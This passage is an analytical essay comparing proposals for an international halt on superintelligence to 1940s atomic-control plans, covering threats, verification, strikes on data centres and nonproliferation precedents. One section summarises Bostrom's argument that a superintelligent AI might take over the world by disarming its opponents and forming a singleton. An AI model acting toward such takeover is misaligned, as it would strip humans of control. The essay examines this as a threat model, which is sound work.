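Perkins classified Russell's threats by whether he expected the Soviet Union to give way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments that understand the danger to sign, and they think a clear threat from a strong coalition would probably deter a leader who doesn't understand it. By Perkins's test, this is a threat expected to succeed, like Russell's in 1947, and it depends on a similar guess about how governments think. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that their case is "not actually that hard of an argument to follow", but that doesn't distinguish it from Russell's, which was also easy to follow.

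The halt proposals rely mainly on persuasion with the United States and China, as Russell did with the Soviet Union in his 1945 House of Lords speech. Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that the political will for a halt does not currently exist, and they would start with smaller steps. They would threaten or use force against the remaining countries only after the United States and China had joined, whereas Russell wanted to use a threat to bring in the main rival.

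It is less clear what advocates of a halt would do if they came to expect refusal. Perkins thought Russell less blameworthy because he stopped proposing the threat, at least in public, once he expected it to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares leave little room for dropping the threat, because they think saving humanity could justify even a war. Someone who believes that has a reason to carry out the threat even if the other side is very unlikely to obey, which is closer to Russell's private letter to Marseille than to his speeches. If waiting risks extinction, comparing the expected harms favours force even at low probabilities, unless the war could be nearly as destructive or would leave most of the risk in place. Both exceptions are serious when the target has nuclear weapons.

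### Control over an activity inside every country

The 2025 proposal centers on controlling advanced chips, much as the American consultants' 1946 plan centered on controlling uranium, the one material essential to atomic energy. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they come from a few factories, while uranium was found in unexpected places. But better AI methods can compensate for having fewer chips, so the proposal would also restrict research.

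The consultants wanted their authority to do its own weapons research partly so that its inspectors could recognise new methods. A halt is supposed to stop most of the equivalent research everywhere, which means inspectors might not recognise a new method if a secret laboratory found one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about verification. They argue that it has worked when inspectors could easily tell the forbidden activity from civilian work and the activity was not part of the wider economy. They think a national project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions.

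That may be true of a project on the scale of the wartime bomb programme. But the halt drafts set their limit far lower, at a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary commercial model. At that level inspectors would have to police normal business, much as the consultants would have had to police power stations. A higher limit would be easier to verify but would leave less margin if a dangerous model needed less computation than expected.

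### A ban that also binds its enforcers

Russell wanted the one country with atomic bombs to threaten a country that had none. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs, but only in the plan's final stage. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, and under a halt the enforcers would have to stop their own training along with everyone else. A country can more easily ask others to give something up when it is giving up the same thing, and stopping together removes much of the old argument over who should go first.

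Inspectors would record the location of every large cluster of chips, and the drafts let members bomb clusters that break the rules. The Chinese government might therefore still see a chip register as a list of targets, much as Soviet officials saw a survey of their uranium.

The United States would also be in a better position if the agreement collapsed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that tighter export controls could give the United States roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Since the drafts leave existing chips working, whoever has the most chips could restart fastest. This advantage resembles the "hidden U.S. veto" that Zaidi and Dafoe found in the 1946 plan. China would probably want a limit on the total number of chips before it signed.

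Other countries, such as France and India, would have a different complaint, that they would be subject to the same limits as the United States and China without a vote on them. Under MIRI's agreement, those two countries would at first make every decision.

### Whether superintelligence endangers its builder

Stalin had good reason to think an atomic bomb would make him safer. Advocates of a halt argue that superintelligence would instead kill its builders along with everyone else, and that a government refusing to stop would therefore be mistaken about its own interest.

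Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, taking no position on how likely a country is to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue only that a system powerful enough to defeat a rival superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own country if that country lost control of it, so the reason for racing is also a reason not to race. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody race and races only if it thinks others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the others do.

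Which of these games a government is playing depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Let V be the value of winning the race and keeping control, X the loss if control fails, R the value of a world in which nobody races, and d the chance of losing control. A government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone only if

R > (1 − d)V − dX, which is the same as d > (V − R) / (V + X).

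A leader who values success at 10, mutual restraint at 4 and extinction at −100 prefers restraint once d exceeds about 5.5 per cent. A government could therefore want a halt without accepting that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. For the atomic bomb in 1946, d was close to zero, and even the frankest explanation would not have changed what Stalin wanted. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race in a similar way and finds that adding shared risks of catastrophe could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible.

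This is the best argument that the halt proposals could succeed where the Baruch Plan failed, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that governments may not believe the danger is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that thought d was 1 per cent would see stronger countries preparing to bomb its industry because of a theory, and would not see itself as suicidal.

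The other weakness is that a government can believe in the danger and go ahead anyway. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending life on earth, and that the question would have taken ten years to settle. He suspects that the project's leaders might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would accept the risk first. A shared danger therefore leads to restraint only if each government also believes that the others take it seriously.

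### Attacking facilities, and countries that can retaliate

The halt drafts aim force at data centres and chips. A strike on a data centre would kill far fewer people than the attack on Soviet cities that Harmon's committee studied. This is an important moral difference from most plans of the 1940s. But some advocates of preventive war also talked about attacking facilities. Groves wrote of destroying a country's capacity to make atomic weapons, and Anderson wanted to bomb five "A-bomb nests". Their critics worried about the war that would follow.

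In 1947 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs with which to answer an attack. Today China, Russia and the United States could each use nuclear weapons against countries that tried to enforce a halt on them. Those countries would more closely resemble the American officers who, in 1953 and 1954, considered war with a country that already had a nuclear arsenal.

Researchers disagree about whether a limited attack on such a country is feasible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher's criticism of the MAIM proposal, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The objection about targets applies equally to the halt drafts, but the one about thresholds applies less because the drafts set a limit on computation.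 A government would still need good enough intelligence to know that a rival had exceeded that limit.

Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might need to destroy only enough data centres or chip factories to remove its rival's lead, and could hope that a cyberattack or conventional strike would not provoke a nuclear response. They point out that having these milder options could make an attack more likely. A treaty that authorises only limited strikes could have the same effect, since a government may be more willing to start a conflict that it expects to stay small.

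In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work in a data centre. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then, the drafters themselves say, it might be too late to stop the project safely.

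### Bostrom's use of the atomic monopoly

Bostrom had already discussed the American monopoly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the relevant chapter, he wanted to know whether a power with a decisive lead would use it to create a "singleton", a single authority that nobody could challenge. The United States could have tried this between 1945 and 1949 by threatening or attacking the Soviet Union, as Russell and von Neumann wanted, or more gently through something like the Baruch Plan, but it did neither effectively.

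Bostrom then asks whether a superintelligent AI would hold back in the same way, and gives several reasons why it might not. People are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not be. Human organisations also have to worry about internal rebellion, while an AI could act as a single agent. And an AI might be able to disarm its opponents without the enormous loss of life and expense of bombing Soviet cities. Bostrom uses the episode to think about what an AI might do, not to recommend that states enforce a ban.

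The example is weaker than it looks, because the United States probably did not have a decisive lead. It had few bombs for most of those years, and Harmon's committee expected them to achieve little. American restraint is therefore little evidence of how a government, or anything else, would behave if it could easily take over the world. This does not weaken Bostrom's argument about AI, which depends mostly on the differences between AI systems and human organisations.

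### Proposals for a Baruch Plan for AI

Some people want to repeat the Baruch Plan of 1946 with a better procedure. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI", negotiated so that no great power could block it at the start. His model is the making of the American constitution, in which two states convened three more at Annapolis in 1786, a larger convention followed, and only nine of the thirteen states had to ratify the constitution. For AI, as few as seven countries would agree on the rules for an assembly and invite the rest. Richer, more populous and more powerful countries would initially have more votes, and the United States and China could join only together.

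The veto was not the main obstacle in 1946, though, because the Soviet Union rejected international ownership just as firmly. Guerreschi acknowledges that the great powers would have to join eventually, so his procedure postpones the hardest part, as did Einstein's plan to begin without the Soviet Union. Guerreschi hopes that early members with important parts of the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would give the coalition some bargaining power. Einstein's federation would have had less to bargain with in dealing with Stalin, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and could hardly defy it.

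His plan also differs from a halt because it includes a shared international laboratory. The laboratory would mainly develop AI that people can control, but it would also research safe superintelligence in case it had to build one before anyone else did. The Acheson–Lilienthal authority would likewise have worked on the technology that it denied to others. Countries might prefer a share in such a laboratory to a ban, although anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would think the laboratory just as dangerous as a national one.

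### Research on preventive attack in an AI race

Another group of writers uses the history to ask whether a race could cause a war. Ferguson compares the present to the years between August 1945 and August 1949, as seen from the weaker side. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, and by his account China would have nothing comparable for at least six months. Ferguson argues that unless Xi Jinping trusts the United States to restrain itself, China may consider acting first. It might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and so of the company that makes most advanced chips, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. He wants the two countries to agree on arms control for AI before that happens.

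Ferguson calls his comparison imperfect, and the differences are large. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, so the American lead was much shorter than the atomic monopoly. Faced with that monopoly, Stalin built his own bomb and did not attack. This suggests that a country behind in AI would first try to catch up, though Stalin had no rival factory close enough to seize.

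Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treats the problem more systematically. It sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI, meaning AI that can match or exceed humans. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so people who warn governments about it may be increasing the danger.

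This is a problem for halt advocates, whose plan depends on convincing leaders that superintelligence is possible and close. They could reply that leaders also need to believe nobody could control it. A leader who believes that has a reason to join a ban, while one who thinks superintelligence would let a rival dominate the world has a reason to race or attack. The reply is sound in theory, but a warning may easily convince a government that superintelligence would be powerful without convincing it that nobody could control it. Russell and the officers around Anderson agreed that the bomb was terrible but drew different conclusions.

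Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would be decisive enough to make an attack worthwhile only if it arrived in a sudden leap and could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that falls behind has less to fear from its rival and less reason to attack. But a government could still start a war because it mistakenly believed superintelligence would be decisive. American officers overestimated what bombing could achieve, and some of them wanted to attack because of it.

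*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading country could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, and argues that a little more confidence might be enough to keep a rival from going to war. This addresses a weakness in Russell's threat, since Stalin would have had only an American promise that no further demands would follow. AI makes the problem harder in one way, because promises about how a government will use a superintelligence are difficult to check until it has one.

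### Fears of a coercive world order

The halt proposals also revive an old worry about world government. In the 1940s Borgese warned that an authority with power only to keep the peace would become a world police state. A council that could inspect computing facilities, restrict research and approve attacks would have less power than the federation he had in mind, but more than any international body has now. President Trump expressed the same fear more bluntly in November 2026, when he objected to "globalist regulation" of AI.

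In his 2019 paper, Bostrom gives the usual reply that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. The comparison is fair, but its conclusion depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the government would prevent it. Bostrom calls it an open question whether technology will make civilisation as vulnerable as he supposes in the paper.

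Katzke and Futerman point out that racing threatens freedom too. A government that built a superintelligence quickly and in secret would give unprecedented power to the few people who controlled it. They think this would probably be incompatible with democratic checks. On their view, a society could lose its liberties by refusing international control as well as by accepting it. Even so, a halt would need much stronger limits on its inspectors than the drafts provide. For instance, the rule against overthrowing governments would not protect a researcher whose own government used the treaty as an excuse to watch her.

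### Whether nonproliferation is a better precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on 1946 than on the later effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is understandable, because governments rejected the Baruch Plan but adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and most have kept to it. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty despite their Cold War rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might have a similar interest in preventing anyone else from building a superintelligence.

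But the treaty allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. They promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. Under a halt, the leading countries would have to give up the technology themselves, so the Baruch Plan is the closer precedent. Nonproliferation is a reasonable guide to how the United States and China could police weaker countries once those two had agreed to a halt, but it is little help in working out how to get them to agree.

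The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would also be too poor for a ban that must never fail. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested their first bombs since 1968. If a halt failed at random at the same average rate, three times in 58 years, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 80 years without a failure. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it could fail no more than about once every 115 years on average.

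The comparison may be too harsh. Those three countries wanted bombs because they expected to be safer with them, and advocates of a halt hope nobody will feel that way about superintelligence. A large data centre is also easier to find than a small enrichment plant, and inspectors might catch a violation before anyone finished building. But making a bomb still takes uranium or plutonium, whereas better methods could steadily reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

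The history of nonproliferation offers the least guidance on enforcing a halt against countries that already have nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel bombed Iran before it had a nuclear weapon, but nobody bombed North Korea after it tested one. In 1964 some American officials wanted to attack China's nuclear programme, but President Johnson did not order an attack. If the United States, China or Russia decided to break a halt, other governments would find little precedent in this history for any response except sanctions and negotiation.
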